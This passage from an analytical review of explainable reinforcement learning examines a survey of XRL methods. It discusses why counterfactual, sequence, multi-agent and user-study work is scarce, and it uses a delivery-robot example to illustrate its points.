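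Comparisons of two policies are even scarcer. Saulières found only two works that explain how one agent's behaviour differs from another's. One picks out the states where the difference affects performance, and the other looks for differences in preferences. A company that updates its robots' software could use such a method to check whether the robots recharge earlier with the new version than with the old one.

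### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have to be different for the agent to act differently, as in "With the battery at 60%, the robot would have delivered." In the preprint, Saulières cites a survey by Gajcin and Dusparic for the view that XRL has too few methods of this kind. Saulières's own lists support this view. Only five of the 54 works on the importance of inputs generate a counterfactual state, and six works generate a counterfactual sequence.

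Generating a believable state is difficult when the agent's input is an image. Three of the five works use a pair of neural networks, one that produces images and one trained to tell them from real ones. Olson and colleagues add a network that compresses a game screen, leaving out whatever relates to the agent's choice of action. The image-producing network learns to rebuild the screen from this compressed version and the probabilities of the agent's actions. If a researcher raises the probability of "move left", the network produces a similar screen in which the agent should move left.

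The result may be a situation that could never occur. In one *Ms. Pac-Man* screen, for example, the character was missing. A later method by Huber, Demmler and colleagues placed her, partly visible, in a safe area on the left of the maze.

Even a realistic state may be impossible to bring about. The smallest change that would make the robot deliver might be for the customer to live 1 km closer. The company can't arrange that, but it can charge the robot for longer. Research on algorithmic recourse, which mostly concerns classifiers and similar models, looks for changes that people can make. For example, Karimi and colleagues minimise the cost of the actions needed to reach the new situation, rather than the difference between the new situation and the current one.

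Saulières considers 11 XRL works close to algorithmic recourse but identifies only one that draws on it directly. In that work, Gajcin and Dusparic search for a counterfactual state that the agent can reach from its current state through its own actions.

### Several agents, human knowledge and real use

Explanations of several agents acting together are also uncommon. Saulières lists 17 works that imitate a policy with a decision tree and nine that imitate it with another kind of graph. Only three of these 26 works focus on settings with several agents. Bekkemoen, as well as Milani and colleagues, deliberately excluded or limited such work in their surveys, so their lists can't show how much exists.

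Explaining each agent separately may not be enough. IVIPER, which extends VIPER to several agents, produces a good decision tree for each agent but does not account for how they coordinate. If two delivery robots shared a charger, separate trees could describe when each robot usually charges but miss that one waits while the other is on its way. IVIPER's developers introduced a second version, MAVIPER, to address this problem.

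Qing and colleagues also found few papers that use human knowledge to train explainable agents, for example through recordings annotated by people or commands given while an agent is learning. They write that the results "strongly indicate" benefits for both explainability and performance. With so few papers, the evidence is promising but not strong, especially if researchers are less likely to publish failed attempts.

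Human knowledge is more common in the explanations themselves. Madumal and colleagues drew the causal graph for *StarCraft II* by hand, but the agent didn't use it to choose its actions. Qing and colleagues also argue that human knowledge is harder to use to improve agents that people can't understand. The shortage of readable agents may partly explain why few agents learn from what people know.

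Researchers know little about how explanations perform in real deployments. Qing and colleagues call the lack of explainability the main obstacle to using deep RL outside simulations. If they are right, researchers have few working systems in which to test explanations, and companies have little evidence that explanations would make such systems safe to use. But the obstacle isn't absolute. Companies already use RL for recommendations and for matching drivers with passengers, and researchers could study explanations in those systems.

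Tests of explanations in deployed systems seem scarce, but this is an impression, because Saulières's survey doesn't count them. The survey covers work on practical subjects, including traffic lights, emergency control of power grids, and heating and ventilation. However, a paper about traffic lights doesn't necessarily test its explanations on traffic engineers at work. Saulières calls for more comparisons, metrics, user studies and interfaces, but doesn't list tests in deployed systems separately. The five user studies described earlier all took place in games or a simple grid, which is consistent with such tests being scarce.

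### Methods carried over from classifiers

Saulières conjectures ("We assume") that XRL researchers neglect sequences because they follow research on classifiers, models that assign each input to a category. Most methods for classifiers explain either one output or the whole model. Researchers who apply this approach to RL explain either one action or the whole policy.

Some evidence supports it. Fifteen of the works on single actions use variants of SHAP or LIME. SHAP approximates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to an opaque model's outputs for inputs similar to the one in question. Researchers mainly use SHAP to explain classifiers, but six works also apply it to policies, usually by calculating the values for every state in one or more episodes and plotting them over time. For the delivery robot, such a plot would show how much the battery reading influenced each decision,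 but not that skipping the charger in the morning led to the breakdown at noon.

But XRL researchers have also developed explanations that make no sense for an ordinary classifier. The 31 works on expected outcomes explain an action by the states, rewards or later events that should follow it. These works still explain only single actions, so something besides the classifier approach must also have contributed to the neglect of sequences.

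The scarcity of work on counterfactual explanations also counts against the theory that XRL researchers simply copied research on classifiers. Such explanations are well established in that research, but XRL has only 11 works on counterfactual states and sequences.

Technical difficulty may be a better explanation because it accounts for the scarcity of work on both counterfactual explanations and sequences, though it is also a conjecture. A method that uses an alternative sequence usually needs a model or simulation of the environment to determine what would have happened after a different decision. Saulières's methods for finding the important actions in a sequence also need the functions that describe how the environment works. By contrast, engineers can calculate SHAP values for one decision from the policy and a set of recorded states.

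### The cost of user studies

Xiong and colleagues cited time and money among their reasons for using automatic measures in XRL-Bench. Payments to lay participants are probably not the main expense of a user study. Madumal and colleagues tested 120 people for about 40 minutes each, or 80 hours in total. At an assumed $10 an hour, paying participants in a similar experiment would cost $800.

Preparation may take more effort, because researchers have to build an interface, write questions with clear answers and make sure that participants understand them. Some participants in a study by Towers and colleagues were confused despite a comprehension check at the start. Next time, the researchers would write clearer descriptions and add checks throughout the survey to catch people who rush. A team that usually works on algorithms may have no experience with this.

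Experts are also much harder to recruit than online volunteers. Air traffic controllers, for example, have little spare time, and a realistic test with them would need a simulator. Cost therefore explains the lack of studies with experts more convincingly than the lack of studies with lay users.

The cost of participants is a poor explanation for the lack of comparisons between methods. Researchers can compare the fidelity of two surrogate models on a computer without paying anyone. If that cost were the main obstacle, computer-based comparisons should be much more common than user studies, but Saulières reports 55 papers with each. This argument fails if one of the two figures is a mistake. Comparisons also take work, since a team may have to rebuild another team's method before testing it.

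### Few shared benchmarks

Saulières considers the lack of a unified way to compare methods a shortcoming of the field, and Qing and colleagues say that XRL has no standard evaluation criteria. XRL-Bench appeared in 2024, the last year the survey covers, so most of the 238 papers could not have used it. It also compares only methods that score the importance of inputs.

Still, some researchers have compared similar methods without a common benchmark. One version of MoËT, a method that combines several decision trees, matched the original agent more closely than VIPER did and earned more reward. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues likewise compared their trees with the linear model U-trees of Liu and colleagues. In both cases the methods imitate a neural network, so the researchers could measure how well each one imitated it.

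Different kinds of explanation are harder to compare. A saliency map doesn't choose actions, so it has no fidelity in the sense that a surrogate policy does. Wäldchen and colleagues partly addressed this problem using the game Connect Four. An agent sees only the parts of the board that an explanation method marks as important, and the researchers record whether it can win. The test can compare methods that mark important inputs, but it would not work for a written reason or a video summary.

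The lack of benchmarks therefore helps explain why researchers rarely compare different kinds of explanation. It doesn't explain why they rarely compare two methods of the same kind, and a user study of a single method doesn't need a benchmark. Benchmarks may themselves be scarce partly because few authors want to compare their methods.

### Success measured by reward

RL researchers can judge any agent by the reward it collects, so those who build a readable policy may be satisfied once it collects as much reward as a neural network, even if nobody has tried to read it. This is another conjecture, based on how researchers evaluate their work and not on anything they have said about their motives.

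The table by Qing and colleagues fits this account, since at most three of its 21 works on readable agents (14%) went beyond reporting performance and describing the explanation. In Saulières's survey, 23% of papers had user studies. The difference is weak evidence because the two groups of papers overlap and the surveys used different rules.

Researchers' use of reward to measure success is less likely to explain the lack of user studies of post-hoc explanations. Adding a saliency map to a trained agent doesn't change how much reward the agent collects, so the map's developers need another measure, and a user study is an obvious candidate. If measuring reward discourages user studies, they should be rarer for readable policies than for post-hoc explanations. Dividing the 55 papers with user studies into these two groups could test this.

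### Undefined terms

Puiutta and Veith hold that undefined terms make XRL work harder to understand, as do Qing and colleagues. Such terms also make it hard to combine results such as leaf counts and prediction tests. But researchers can compare explanations without agreeing on a definition. A team could give one group of people a decision tree and another a set of reward bars, then report which group better predicted the delivery robot's next action.

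Undefined terms may indirectly make user studies scarcer, because authors who can call a short decision tree interpretable without further evidence have less reason to recruit participants. A comparison with research on classifiers could partly test this, since researchers there disagree about the same words. If user studies were much more common in that field, the disputed vocabulary could not be the main reason they are scarce in XRL.

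### Low demand

Some studies may be scarce because few people need them. Saulières attributes the small number of works on sequences to "low interest" among researchers. In the preprint, Saulières encouraged more of this work to make XRL methods more varied, though variety alone is not a good reason to develop a method. The recommendation doesn't appear in the conclusion of the published version.

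Low demand plausibly explains why some of the groups in the survey are so small. Only three works use LIME to explain actions, probably because a common version of SHAP builds on LIME and does a similar job, so few researchers need both. Six works express a policy as an equation, which is useful mainly when the agent's action is a quantity, such as a steering angle, that can be calculated from other quantities.

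The same argument applies to some of the missing user studies. Some XRL methods produce explanations for software to check, although Saulières holds that researchers should evaluate every method with at least a user study. VIPER's decision trees were used to verify properties of a policy, for example that it never loses at *Pong*. One version of the MoËT model was converted into a logical formula that a program could check. Asking participants whether they found the trees satisfying would not make either check more reliable.

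Four of the five visual toolkits that Saulières lists are meant to help experts find faults in an agent. Their developers could test them by counting the faults engineers find with and without the tool. That would still be a user study, but it wouldn't need lay participants or questions about trust.

Low demand doesn't justify skipping tests with people when authors claim that an explanation helps people understand an agent, because only such tests can show whether it does. Demand is also hard to judge from published papers, because the people most likely to ask why a robot broke down are its operators, who don't usually write XRL papers. As long as most agents run only in simulations, there are few operators to ask. Researchers could start by asking companies that already use RL which questions about their agents the staff can't answer.
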